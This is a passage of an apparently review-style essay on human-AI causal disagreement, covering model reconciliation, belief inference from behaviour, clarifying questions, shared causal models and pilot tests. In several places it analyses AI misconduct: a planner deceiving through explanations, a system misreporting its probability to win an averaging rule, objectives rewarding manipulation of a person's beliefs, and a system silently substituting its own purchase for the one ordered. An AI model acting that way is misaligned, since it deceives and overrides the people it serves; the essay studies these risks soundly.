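At a change of shift, the system doesn't even have a question from the person to answer, because the outgoing worker has to leave a report for a successor who may not have been chosen yet. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, argue that a system in this position shouldn't try to estimate the successor's beliefs, because nobody could check the estimate. They instead reconcile the computer's log of the task with the outgoing worker's written report.

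Their software turns both records into simple facts, such as "Lily is in Room 1", and matches them up. It labels each fact with its source, keeps both versions when the records conflict, and removes facts that later events have made outdated. For example, if a patient needed medicine at 10:05 and received it at 10:10, the software removes the fact that the patient needs it. A language model then writes the report from the remaining facts.

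To test this, 13 students spent ten minutes playing a video game loosely based on a hospital floor, fetching items and carrying messages for five patients. They then wrote a report for someone who would take over. The game's log recorded movements and deliveries but not conversations, so the log and the report each contained information that the other lacked. Bishop and colleagues compared every report with the true state of the game, estimating how much searching it would save a successor and how much effort its errors would waste.

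The reconciled reports saved a median of 549 units of effort, compared with 159 for the students' own reports. Errors in the reconciled reports wasted 46 units, compared with 136 for the students' reports and 180 for reports that the same language model, GPT-4.1-mini, wrote directly from both records. Errors in reports from the log alone wasted a median of zero units, but those reports saved less effort.

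Reconciling the two records first seemed less necessary with a newer model. When GPT-5.6-terra wrote reports directly from the records, the median combined penalty for missing and false information was 203 units, compared with 233 when it used the reconciled facts and 370 for the original reconciled reports. The paper's discussion nonetheless calls this comparison untested. Bishop and colleagues still think it is useful to be able to inspect where each fact came from and where the records conflict. No successor used the reports, so these figures are estimates of a report's value.

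The method's omissions matter more for causal disagreement. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports passed on strategy, warnings and other lessons, including what had to happen before something else could. The software had no category for such statements and mostly dropped them. A similar report at the subscription company would record which boxes were late and which customers had received offers, but not that the outgoing manager blamed the couriers. A successor could therefore inherit a plan without learning the causal belief behind it.

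### Whether causal information helps people decide

All these methods assume that correct causal information improves a person's decisions. In *How causal information affects decisions*, Zheng, Marsh and colleagues (2020) found that this depends on the topic.

In Zheng and colleagues' first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a half-hour walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less television. The researchers counted the healthy diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. Of the people given no extra information, 88.8% chose it, compared with 82.7% of those who saw a short text about the causes of weight gain and 80.1% of those who saw the same information as an arrow diagram.

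In a second experiment, participants answered a question about how a man with type 2 diabetes could control his blood sugar. A diagram raised accuracy from 69.9% to 86.6% among people who didn't have the disease. Among those who did, accuracy fell from 61.5% to 50.0%, but this group had only 23 members and the fall wasn't statistically significant.

Confidence changed in the same directions. In a third experiment, the diagram reduced the share of people who were very confident about the weight question from 83% to 70%. Among people without diabetes who answered the diabetes question, the diagram raised that share from 42% to 69%.

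One explanation is that people struggle to combine a diagram with beliefs they already hold. They can read diagrams, since 92% answered correctly when a simple one described switches on an imaginary conveyor belt. But the results of the fourth experiment fit this explanation less well. On a question about retirement savings, causal information lowered accuracy from 70% to 58%, and the drop didn't depend reliably on people's experience with retirement plans or on how much they thought they knew. The benefit to people without diabetes also didn't recur with a different diabetes question.

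In *Causal information changes how we reason*, Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with 337 people and four questions about health and money. Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% when it was given as text and 50.1% when it was given as a diagram. This time, participants also explained their choices and described how the information compared with what they already believed.

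People who read a text that partly matched their beliefs tended to decide worse, while those whose beliefs didn't match it at all tended to decide better. Among people who saw a diagram, those who relied on it entirely did best. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that merging two overlapping accounts is harder than following one and ignoring the other. Participants judged the match themselves after answering, so the study comes close to measuring a causal mismatch but can't establish that the mismatch caused the mistakes.

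Some of the mistakes may not have been about causes. One question was about a man with high blood pressure who was at risk of diabetes, and the correct answer was to take medication for his blood pressure. A participant preferred exercise because "we're overmedicating people". Someone could reject the medication for that reason and still believe it would work.

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) found that people made the best decisions with small diagrams that contained only the causes relevant to the question. Larger diagrams led to worse decisions, and so did a small amount of irrelevant information. Highlighting the relevant part of a large diagram improved decisions.

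This is the best evidence for short explanations like the one for Fetch. The earlier experiments used general diagrams that covered several possible decisions, whereas model reconciliation covers only what matters for one plan. But a person who accepts one change and keeps the rest of their model still has only a partial match, and Kleinberg and colleagues found problems with partial matches. None of these experiments gave participants a set of changes computed from their own beliefs, so they don't show which effect would be stronger.

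Kleinberg and Marsh also didn't test what happens when the information is wrong. They built each small diagram around an answer they had already designated as correct. A system that is mistaken about gifts could produce an equally clear diagram that leads to the wrong answer.

### Teaching a concept the person lacks

A list of changes is useful only if the person understands the terms in it. "Moving requires a tucked arm" is clear to anyone who can see the robot, but a system may base a plan on a pattern that people have no word for.

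Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, studied this problem with AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself without human supervision. They developed a way to extract concepts from it that appeared to go beyond existing human knowledge, and presented each one through chess positions that exemplify it. All four top grandmasters who took part got better at solving such positions.

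The result suggests that examples can convey things that are missed by a verbal explanation. Instead of describing the pattern, the company's system might show the person a dozen customers who left in the month their gift subscription ran out. But the sample was only four people, and they were tested on selected positions rather than full games.

Chess is also an unusually favourable case. AlphaZero plays better than any person, so its concepts are probably worth learning, and a player who doubts a move can test it by playing it out. Nobody has comparable evidence that a language model understands a particular company's customers better than the person who runs its subscriptions. Even in chess, the grandmasters' improvement on these positions showed that they had learned something from the program, but it didn't show that they shared its reasons for choosing a move.

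### When the system's model is the wrong one

Model reconciliation changes only the person's model. Every step moves M^H toward M^R, so the search can't show that the person was right. If the system is wrong about gifts, the search will find the smallest set of false statements that makes renewal offers look like the best plan, and this set will meet the formal definition of a complete explanation.

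Chakraborti and colleagues require every change to the person's model to agree with the planner's model. Without that rule, they point out, the planner could deceive people by giving explanations that its own model contradicts. The rule ensures that the explanation is honest, but not that it is true, since the planner's model may be wrong. They acknowledge that when nobody knows the truth, the system may need to consider several possible models and refine them in conversation with the person.

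A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the system identifies the right one of two possible causes 80% of the time, the person does so 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They disagree in 38% of cases. The system is right in 24% of all cases and the person in the other 14%. Three policies give different results:

- If the person never gives way, they are right 70% of the time.
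- If they always give way, they are right 80% of the time.
- If they give way only when they are wrong, they are right 94% of the time.

If explanations persuade the person equally well whether they are true or false, the person can therefore never do better than the system alone. If the system were right only 60% of the time, such explanations would make the person worse off. The person could get closer to 94% only if explanations were less convincing when wrong.

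The evidence is mixed on whether a model's suggestions and explanations mislead people. In the nephrology trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, incorrect suggestions from GPT-5 hardly ever led clinicians to abandon a correct diagnosis, but the clinicians were mostly specialists judging cases in their own field. In Hong and Roth's experiment, explanations made people much more confident in their predictions of a model's answers but barely more accurate.

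Letting the person correct the system, as Besch and colleagues do, helps when the person can see the answer. Someone looking at a drawer can tell that it is closed more reliably than a robot with a poor camera angle, so here the robot's model changes instead of the person's. Deferring to either one doesn't work for the subscription company, because neither the person nor the system can see why customers cancel.

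The person can still use the explanation as a list of claims to check. It is the smallest set of changes that makes the plan optimal in their model, so if they have good reason to reject any one change, the rest won't be enough. The case for renewal offers depends entirely on the claim that lapsing gifts produce enough cancellations for offers to prevent. Before spending anything, the person can check how many of last December's cancellations were one-year gift subscriptions that had run out.

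## Inferring what the person believes, and asking

Model reconciliation requires a copy of the person's model, and it changes only that model. A system could instead infer what the person believes from what they do, and then help them get the result they want despite their mistaken beliefs. It could also ask them what they believe.

### Reading beliefs from actions

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) proposes that a person's poor action may be a good one in the world as they believe it to be, rather than the result of carelessness, a bias or an odd preference. For example, a driver who skids on ice may be steering correctly for a dry road. Earlier researchers had inferred students' false beliefs by choosing from a fixed list of candidates. The paper's method can also estimate continuous quantities, such as how much inertia someone expects an object to have.

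The method builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. That technique normally assumes that the person knows what their actions will do, and solves for the reward. Reddy and colleagues reverse this. They watch people perform tasks with a known reward, R, and solve for T, the person's beliefs about what each action does. Three equations describe the person:

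- π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′), summing over all available actions a′
- Q(s,a) = E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)], where the next state s′ follows the person's beliefs T(s′|s,a)
- V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), summing over all available actions a

Q(s,a) is how good action a looks to the person in state s, including the value V of whatever they expect to follow, discounted by γ. Under the first equation, the person takes better-looking actions more often, but not always. The algorithm, inverse soft Q-learning, searches for the T that makes the recorded actions most probable while keeping Q consistent with T. It can't learn T by recording what followed each action, because what the person expected may never have happened.

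The subscription company provides a one-step example. In the earlier calculation, a person who gave the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.8 expected couriers to succeed with probability 0.60 and renewal offers with probability 0.30. If success is worth 10 points, Q is 6 for couriers and 3 for offers, so this person picks couriers 95% of the time. For someone who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.3, Q is 3.5 for couriers and 5.5 for offers, so they pick couriers 12% of the time. Seeing a person order couriers once therefore multiplies the odds that they hold the first belief rather than the second by eight.

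The number of points represents how reliably the observer thinks people choose the better option, and the result depends on it. If success were worth only 1 point, the two people would pick couriers 57% and 45% of the time, and an order would reveal very little. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that real human behaviour differs observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

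### Doing what the person meant

Once the system has an estimate of T, it can look for the outcome the person was aiming at and choose the real action most likely to produce it. If the person chooses a_H, the system instead carries out

a = argmin D_KL( T(s′|s,a_H) ‖ T_real(s′|s,a) )

Here D_KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term is what the person expects from their own action, and the second is what would really follow from each action the system could take.

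At the company, the person orders faster couriers and expects a cancellation rate of 4%. The system's model predicts a rate of 6% with faster couriers and 3% with renewal offers. Because 3% is closer to the 4% the person expects, the system would buy renewal offers instead.

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated people whose false beliefs they had chosen. One had to move an object to a target. This simulated person believed that the arrow keys set the object's speed directly and that inertia didn't exist, but the keys controlled acceleration. Without help, the simulated person kept overshooting. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs, and with help the object tended to go straight to the target.

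They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds with help and 45 without, in varying order. The help came from a model of beliefs fitted to earlier participants' unassisted play. Afterwards, the researchers fitted a model to each person's play and checked that it matched the earlier one.

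The players behaved as if the game ran more slowly than it did, which made them seem to underestimate gravity. With help, their rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. They also switched between actions 84 times a minute with help, compared with 18 without it, while the lander's average speed fell by 30%. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

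This is good evidence that the help worked, but weaker evidence that the players held the inferred belief. Someone who knew the game's exact speed but couldn't press the buttons fast enough might play the same way. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the players' true beliefs, and that people may understand the real physics but plan with a simpler version. The researchers also didn't compare their method with just slowing the lander down.

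The inference was also fairly easy because the algorithm only had to weigh 100 random combinations of seven physics settings, of which game speed mattered most. An algorithm that searched only over settings couldn't represent a person who has never thought of lapsing gifts.

### One action, two explanations

An action can look strange because the person has an unusual goal or because they have an unusual belief. Suppose one manager wants only fewer cancellations and gives the delay hypothesis a probability of 0.8. A second manager gives it a probability of 0.3, as the system does, but also thinks punctual boxes are worth 5 points in themselves. They value the two actions as follows:

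- Unusual belief: couriers 10 × 0.60 = 6, offers 10 × 0.30 = 3
- Unusual goal: couriers 10 × 0.35 + 5 = 8.5, offers 10 × 0.55 = 5.5

Couriers lead by 3 points in both cases, so both managers order them 95% of the time. The system could watch this choice a thousand times and still not know which manager it was working for. But if the system's causal model is right, the first manager should buy renewal offers and the second should buy couriers.

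Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a much more general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is everything that turns the reward into behaviour, including false beliefs. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. So the manager who orders couriers might want customers to stay, or might want them to leave and be consistently wrong about how to achieve it.

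We would normally reject the second explanation as too complicated. However, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is about as simple as the first, because it only reverses both the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations are simpler still, such as that the manager wants nothing and would have ordered couriers anyway. Watching the manager in more situations doesn't necessarily help. An observer has to assume something about people's goals or reasoning that their behaviour can't establish.

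Reddy and colleagues make two such assumptions, that the observer knows the reward and that it sees the person perform several tasks. With only one task, the algorithm could explain any behaviour by supposing that the person expects every action to lead straight to the goal. Using several tasks rules this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour on all of them. In Lunar Lander, each of the nine landing sites counted as a separate task.

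A useful second task for the company's manager would reward only a reduction in cancellations. For example, the manager might advise another firm for a fee that depends only on that reduction. The manager with the unusual belief would still recommend couriers 95% of the time, while the one with the unusual goal would do so only 12% of the time.

The second assumption is that people's beliefs are close to the truth. The algorithm considers only outcomes that some real action could produce, and treats a mistake as choosing the wrong action for an achievable result. In simulations, this helped when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere, but gave mixed results when the scrambling varied from place to place. The algorithm also requires knowing what the real actions do. That was possible in a video game, but at the company it would mean assuming that the system is right about gifts.

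When Reddy and colleagues tried a method that inferred the rewards and the beliefs together, it did better than chance but much worse than their own method.

Economists have a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that economic models of repeated choice, under certain assumptions, lead to the same formula for π. In both fields, more than one reward can explain the same behaviour. Economists also allow that a choice may look odd because the person sees something the observer doesn't. Rawat and Rust also describe a project that inferred drivers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips. A driver who takes a slow road might enjoy the scenery, wrongly believe the road is faster, or know that the fast road is closed.

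### From game controls to written requests

People send requests to language-model assistants instead of pressing thrusters, but those requests also depend on what they believe. *UserHarness* (2026) applies much the same idea to language-model agents by interpreting a person's action as the result of their goal and their beliefs about the situation, which may be wrong.

Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, give the example of a programmer who sees an error about a missing module and asks an assistant to reinstall it. The module is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the module won't help. An assistant that worked out why the programmer made the request could fix the real problem.

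In an exploratory study of real conversations with coding assistants, Ruan and colleagues judged about 47% of instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for the user's goal. The assistants noticed the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of these cases. In most other cases, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Many of the faulty instructions may have involved forgotten details or unstated preferences, so these figures don't measure how often users had a false causal belief.

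To test assistants more systematically, the researchers built 390 scenarios in which a user's mistaken belief leads to a request. They asked language models for a solution, either directly or with an instruction to infer the user's beliefs and background first. The instruction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's average solution score from 24.4 to 37.5. Asking it to reason step by step raised the score only to 26.0, so general reasoning doesn't explain most of the gain. When the model also had ten turns of earlier conversation, the score reached 68.4. An assistant may therefore learn more from watching someone work on a problem than from reasoning more about a single request.

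Some scenarios involve a clear causal mismatch. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, expecting it to behave like a stock cube. One model accepted this plan and suggested egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 told the cook to prepare the paste differently. In another, a developer blamed wrong certificate paths for a failed database connection, but the actual cause was that the program wasn't passing on its security settings. Qwen3-8B, a small model, first tried to correct the paths, but it found the actual cause after Ruan and colleagues trained it to state the user's beliefs before answering.

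Language models wrote the beliefs and conversations in these scenarios, and another language model scored the answers, although its scores agreed well with those of human raters. The solution scores also improved more than the scores for inferring beliefs, and an assistant can solve the problem without understanding why the person got it wrong.

### Whether language models ask

An assistant that can't tell a strange goal from a strange belief could ask the person which it is. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models ask, and whether asking helps, on 500 generated planning problems, with 100 in each of five standard domains such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and directing rovers.

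Each problem came in two versions. The human's version included two to four false facts about the starting situation, and the robot's version lacked one to five of the human's goals. The human's plan worked only in the human's version. A language model received the plan and both versions, but its copy of the human's version listed only the robot's goals. The model had to name all of the human's goals.

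Both versions had the same rules for what actions do, so the experiment tested mistakes about the starting situation and missing goals, which are similar to a causal mismatch but not the same.

Sikes and Sreedharan tested Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B, and none of them asked a question unprompted. This is weak evidence about what the models would do in an ordinary conversation, because the researchers' prompts asked directly for the human's goals and specified how to format the final answer. The researchers also warned the models that the stated goals might be incomplete or different from what the human had in mind, which real users rarely do.

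In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write questions, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B answered them in the role of the human. The table covers only Gemma and Qwen because many of the Llama and Mistral runs didn't finish. In each cell, the first figure is the share of all goals that the model found, and the second is the share of problems in which it named every goal and added no wrong ones.

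| Domain | Gemma, no questions | Gemma, after questions | Qwen, no questions | Qwen, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 65% / 13% | 83% / 42% | 72% / 19% | 74% / 27% |
| Childsnack | 71% / 20% | 75% / 18% | 74% / 24% | 72% / 13% |
| Driverlog | 63% / 31% | 71% / 32% | 82% / 39% | 79% / 31% |
| Rovers | 62% / 22% | 76% / 21% | 88% / 52% | 84% / 37% |
| Satellite | 47% / 4% | 59% / 8% | 74% / 12% | 72% / 11% |

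Averaged over the five domains, the share of problems that Gemma got completely right rose from 18% to 24%, while Qwen's fell from 29% to 24%. With a slightly different prompt, Gemma improved in every domain and Qwen in three of the five.

The share of goals found overstates how well the models did, because it includes goals they already had. A model that only repeated two known goals out of four would score 50%. Among hidden goals alone, the share Gemma found in Blocksworld rose from 33% to 66%, and the share Qwen found in Rovers fell from 75% to 70%.

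Qwen seems to have done worse partly because the answers led it to add goals the human didn't have. In Rovers, it added such goals in 5% of its responses without questions and 34% with them. DeepSeek's answers were sometimes wrong, and it once claimed that the robot's list of goals was complete. At other times it listed the hidden goals, which left nothing to infer. The results therefore depend on both the questions and how well DeepSeek played the human, so we can't tell how much a real person's answers would help.

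Some of the questions used the plan sensibly. In Rovers, one question was whether the human wanted an image of a certain objective, since the plan included calibrating for it. A similar question at the company would be whether the person wants boxes to be on time for its own sake or only to keep customers.

### When a question is worth asking

Too many questions are also a nuisance. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that estimates how much an answer would improve its next action, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

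Suppose the system assigns equal probability to two cases: the manager values punctual boxes in themselves, or cares only about cancellations. By the system's own model, couriers are worth 8.5 points in the first case and 3.5 in the second, while offers are worth 5.5 in both. Without asking, it would choose couriers, for an expected 6 points. If it asked, it could choose couriers in the first case and offers in the second, for an expected (8.5 + 5.5) / 2 = 7 points. The question is therefore worth asking if answering it takes less than 1 point of the manager's time and trouble. If the system assigned 90% probability to the second case, asking would add only 0.3 points.

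Other methods pick the question that most reduces uncertainty about what the user wants, but that question may not help with the decision. Asking which courier firm the manager prefers, for example, could remove a lot of uncertainty without affecting the choice between couriers and offers.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method on simulated household tasks, such as making an omelette for someone with unstated preferences about milk. The method satisfied 56–59% of the preferences and asked about a fifth as many questions as a model trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. In a separate test of ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for very little clarification when their reasoning effort was set above low. They seem to have used the extra reasoning to answer the question rather than to decide whether they understood it.

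Training models to ask is an active area of research. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) covers open-ended conversations, while *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) addresses cases with little opportunity to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains models using the information gained from a question.

Most work of this kind concerns what the user wants. Ruan and colleagues point out that it often treats the user as a reliable source on the task. If the system asks, "Do you want faster couriers?", the person at the company will honestly say yes. To uncover a causal mismatch, the system needs to ask what the person expects, such as what would happen to cancellations if every box arrived on time.

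Relying on the person to correct the system afterwards has the same weakness. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct an answer, their method sensibly asked fewer questions in advance. But the person at the company would wrongly change a proposal for renewal offers to one for couriers.

### Whether to correct the person or only the result

If the system silently does what the person meant, it leaves the mistaken belief in place and may strengthen it. Suppose the person orders couriers and the system buys renewal offers without telling them. If cancellations then fall below the target, the person will credit the couriers. Using the earlier figures, their probability for the delay hypothesis rises from 0.8 to 0.93.

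If the system is wrong and delays are the cause, the substitution does a different kind of damage. The renewal offers will probably fail, and the person will think that couriers have failed. Their probability for the delay hypothesis then falls to 0.60, as it did after the failed fix described earlier, although this time the hypothesis is true and nobody has tested it.

Help might affect people's sense of understanding. In Lunar Lander, agreement with "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" rose from 4.58 to 6.00 when players had help, even though the system was translating their actions. The rating doesn't show whether they understood the real physics any better. Reddy and colleagues varied the order of the two conditions but didn't report separately how players who started with help performed without it.

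Still, silent help is sometimes reasonable. Nobody can discuss 84 actions a minute, and the player cares about a thruster only because it affects where the lander goes. Reddy and colleagues suggest using their method for prosthetic limbs, and someone reaching for a cup probably cares more that the hand works than about learning how it works. An order for couriers is different because it commits the company's money, other people rely on it, and the person placing it is responsible for it and may have to make the next decision without the system.

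Their method also assumes that the person's beliefs don't change. A player who learns the game's real speed will start firing the thrusters at the right time, but a system that still assumes the old belief will keep adjusting for a mistake the player no longer makes. *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023) instead estimates how a person's beliefs change with practice, using records such as their first attempts at controlling an unfamiliar robot. A robot could use this estimate to try to help the person learn.

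A system can also tell the person what they seem to have missed. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) describes a system that watches someone at home, infers what they believe about the objects around them, and chooses which objects to notify them about. Its estimates differed from people's beliefs substantially less than those beliefs differed from the truth. However, these were beliefs about the state of the home, which the person could check by looking.

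Before it acts on the subscription company's request, the system could state the belief it has inferred: "You seem to expect faster couriers to bring cancellations down to 4%. I expect them to stay at 6%." The person can then defend the prediction, or explain that they want punctual boxes for another reason. The system would learn something from either reply that it couldn't have learned from the request alone.

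## Building and testing a causal model together

Model reconciliation and inference from behaviour do little to correct the system's own causal model. The person and the system could instead write down one model of why customers cancel, argue about it, test the parts they disagree on and revise it based on the results.

### One model that both can edit

Jain and Khurana use the term "collaborative causal sensemaking" for a process in which a person and an AI system build, criticise and revise shared models of causes and goals. The system also learns from the outcomes of their joint decisions.

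They describe the work as a series of decisions under uncertainty. Neither party can fully see the task's true state, such as what the student Ty understands about Newton's third law. At each step, the teacher Dr. Di and her assistant Lev observe something, act, and receive a shared reward r. Each also has a world model, W, and a set of goals, G, and both models and both sets of goals can change as the work goes on. After a surprising quiz, for example, Dr. Di may drop her goal of covering momentum by Friday and go back to the third law.

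A system trained for this would pursue roughly the following objective:

J ≈ E[Σ γᵗrₜ] − λ_W E[d_W] − λ_G E[d_G]

The first term is the expected task reward, with later rewards discounted by γ. The other two are penalties for the distance between the parties' world models and the distance between their goals, each multiplied by a weight λ. The formula is only a sketch, because nobody can observe the person's W or G directly. A system would have to estimate them from what the person does, says and draws. Jain and Khurana suggest that it track only the causes and goals that matter for the task at hand.

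Taken literally, the formula can reward a system for copying a person's mistake. Suppose that lapsing gifts are the real cause of the cancellations, that success counts as 1, and that d_W is the difference between the probabilities that the person and the system give the delay hypothesis (0.8 and 0.3). If the system keeps its view and the company follows its advice, renewal offers succeed with probability 0.7, so the objective is 0.7 − 0.5λ_W. If the system adopts the person's view, it recommends couriers and scores 0.2 with no penalty. Copying therefore scores higher whenever λ_W is above 1. The system could also remove the penalty by persuading the person to adopt its view, whether or not that view was right.

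Jain and Khurana don't want the system to copy the person, and they propose rewarding disagreement when it leads to a test that neither party would have run alone. They list as an open question how to reward alignment without encouraging systems to manipulate people's beliefs.

In the classroom, the process goes through discrepancy, repair and action:

1. Lev notices that Ty's diagrams are right but the verbal explanations are wrong.
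2. Lev suggests that the wording may be the problem, and Dr. Di and Lev test this together.
3. Dr. Di stops re-teaching diagrams and works on vocabulary.
4. Lev proposes activities that suit her preference for discovery over drill, and she chooses and refines them.

Lev also keeps a record so that the next time one of her students gets the procedure right but the explanation wrong, the model checks vocabulary first.

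Jain and Khurana acknowledge that a language model with a good enough prompt can already imitate such a conversation. They want systems that behave this way reliably and retain the resulting causal model between sessions. Their agenda reports no experiments. They support the claim that building a causal model together improves trust and decisions by citing two books, from 1996 and 2014, on how groups of people do it. The books give some reason for optimism, but the groups they describe weren't working with a language model.

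### Training a system to raise a disagreement

Most training data consist of prompts and responses, which record what experts say but not how they change their minds. Jain and Khurana propose simulated "playworlds" that give each party a partial and biased view of the same process. Lev might see only quiz results and Dr. Di only classroom behaviour, so they could succeed only by negotiating a shared diagnosis. Simulated experts could take the human role. Early levels would involve one student and one concept. Later levels would last weeks and add conflicts, such as a principal who wants higher test scores when Dr. Di wants depth.

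If a playworld for the subscription company showed one party the complaints and the other the order records, the two could agree just by pooling what they know, as we saw earlier, and a system could do well by reporting everything it saw. To practise on causal mismatches, the parties would also need to interpret the same data differently. Jain and Khurana allow for this by letting their simulated experts start with different world models. These experts would have to change their minds for the same sorts of reasons as real people, or the system would learn to persuade simulated experts rather than real ones.

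The shared model would be a causal diagram that both parties can inspect and edit. A language model would turn conversation and observations into proposed changes. A separate, simpler program would check the diagram for consistency, work out what would follow from an action and record the source of each change. At the company, Season → Gift lapse → Cancellation would appear as a proposal that the person could accept, delete or mark for testing.

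This would give the person the list of causes that general-purpose assistants lack, if the recommendation comes from the diagram. If the language model decides first and draws the diagram afterwards, the diagram may be no more faithful to how the model decided than written reasoning is.

The record of changes can also list a causal belief as a goal. One of Jain and Khurana's sample entries uses Dr. Di's rejection of three recommendations for drill as evidence that she prefers discovery. She might equally believe that drill wouldn't help Ty. If so, a system that stores this belief as a goal will keep misinterpreting her choices. It would be safer to ask her before saving the entry.

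When the evidence strongly contradicts the expert's view, Jain and Khurana want the system to point out the discrepancy, offer counter-evidence or another causal account, and help the expert revise their model where appropriate. If Dr. Di says to just give Ty the worksheet, Lev might reply that this will raise scores but that the confusion may return when the class reaches momentum. To decide whether to interrupt, the system would weigh the expected benefit against the friction it causes and consider the stakes. Jain and Khurana warn that training against sycophancy could go too far and make the system overconfident or manipulative.

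Arguing back can also damage the working relationship. *Faulty Tools or Disruptive Teammates?* (Matthews, Cumings and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a person and a robot partner each judged whether simulated city scenes contained a threat, and disagreed about most of them. Some participants could question the robot and hear its justification, and some also heard "inner speech" describing how it had reached its view. Others received only a single explanatory message or a statement that the robot meant well. The dialogue and inner speech reduced trust and willingness to compromise, although the researchers had expected them to increase both.

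Matthews and colleagues suggest that conversation made the robot seem like an obstructive colleague, whereas people could accept mistakes from something they saw as a tool. The robot's dialogue was scripted, and it disagreed far more often than most useful assistants would. Inner speech from robots has had good effects in more cooperative settings. So the result suggests that a long defence of the gift theory could make the person less willing to consider it, not that a system should keep quiet about gifts.

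### What a pilot is worth

A test can settle a disagreement about causes that the person and the system can't resolve by argument. Suppose the company could run a pilot that shows for certain whether late boxes or lapsing gifts cause the cancellations. It would then choose the measure that suits the true cause, which succeeds with probability 0.70 in either case. Without the pilot, the person expects couriers to succeed with probability 0.60, and the system's estimate for renewal offers is 0.55. The pilot would therefore raise the probability of success by 0.10 by the person's estimate and 0.15 by the system's. If meeting the target is worth $200,000 to the company, both should accept a pilot that costs less than $20,000.

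They can agree to this even if they agree on nothing else. The person expects the pilot to vindicate the couriers and the system predicts it will vindicate the offers, but each puts the chance of being wrong high enough to make the test worthwhile.

A real pilot may not identify the true cause. If it does so with probability a, whichever cause that is, and the company acts on the result, the chance of success is 0.2 + 0.5a.

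| Accuracy of the pilot | Chance of success | Gain, by the person's estimate | Gain, by the system's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.05 |

The person has no reason to pay for a pilot that is right 80% of the time. Even a result favouring gifts would only lower their probability for the delay hypothesis from 0.8 to 0.5, where couriers and offers look equally good. The surer someone is of their causal model, the more accurate a test has to be before it seems worth running, so the people who most need a pilot may be the least interested in one.

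The gains in the table compare the pilot with each party's own preferred option. But the person is in charge, so without a pilot the company will buy faster couriers, which the system estimates have only a 0.35 chance of success. By the system's estimate, a conclusive pilot would therefore add 0.35. The system would help more by designing a cheap and accurate test than by repeating its case for gifts.

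The amount of data needed depends heavily on the test's design. Suppose the company gives faster couriers to a random group of customers and keeps the old ones for a second group. The person predicts that 4% of the first group and 6% of the second will cancel within a year, while the system predicts 6% for both. If they agree to side with the person when the gap is more than one percentage point, they need about 2,000 customers in each group to reach the right verdict a little over 90% of the time.

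In the holiday season alone, the person predicts 4% for one group and 10% for the other, while the system predicts 13% for both. With a threshold of three points, 500 customers in each group would be enough for similar accuracy. A pilot needs the fewest customers where the two models' predictions differ most, and finding that place requires writing out the predictions of both models.

The person and the system should also agree on the threshold before they see any results. Otherwise the person can decide afterwards that new couriers always start badly. They should also watch for results that neither of them predicted. If the group with faster couriers cancelled more often than the other, the shared diagram would probably be missing a cause.

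### Who decides when there is no time for a test

The company may have to sign a courier contract before the holiday season, when a pilot would be most useful. If it can afford both measures, it can take both without settling the disagreement. Otherwise, it has to choose whose view to act on.

One option is to average the two beliefs. The average of 0.8 and 0.3 is 0.55, which gives couriers a 0.475 chance of success and renewal offers 0.425. The company would buy couriers, just as it would if it deferred to the person. With only two actions available, averaging can't produce a compromise. It leads to the action preferred by whichever party's probability is further from 0.5, whether or not that party's confidence is justified. A system that learned this could get its preferred action chosen by reporting 0.05 instead of 0.3.

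The company could give more weight to the party with the better record. If it counted the system's view twice, the average would be 0.47, and renewal offers would come out ahead, 0.467 to 0.433. But a person who distrusts the system about gifts will probably also dispute the weights, and both parties may have little record on similar questions.

Matthews and colleagues point out that averaging suits some disagreements better than others. Two parties who use the same clues to spot a fraudulent email, but differ over how much a spelling mistake should count, can sensibly settle on a weight in between. When they have different accounts of what happened, there may be no position in between, and compromise then means recognising that the evidence supports one account better than the other. US intelligence analysts construct rival accounts and test them against each other, sometimes by assigning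 them to two teams.

The company's average is a partial exception, because it combines the probabilities of the two accounts without changing the accounts. The average is enough to choose an action, but if the action fails, it gives no guidance on what to do next, since nobody at the company believes the 0.55.

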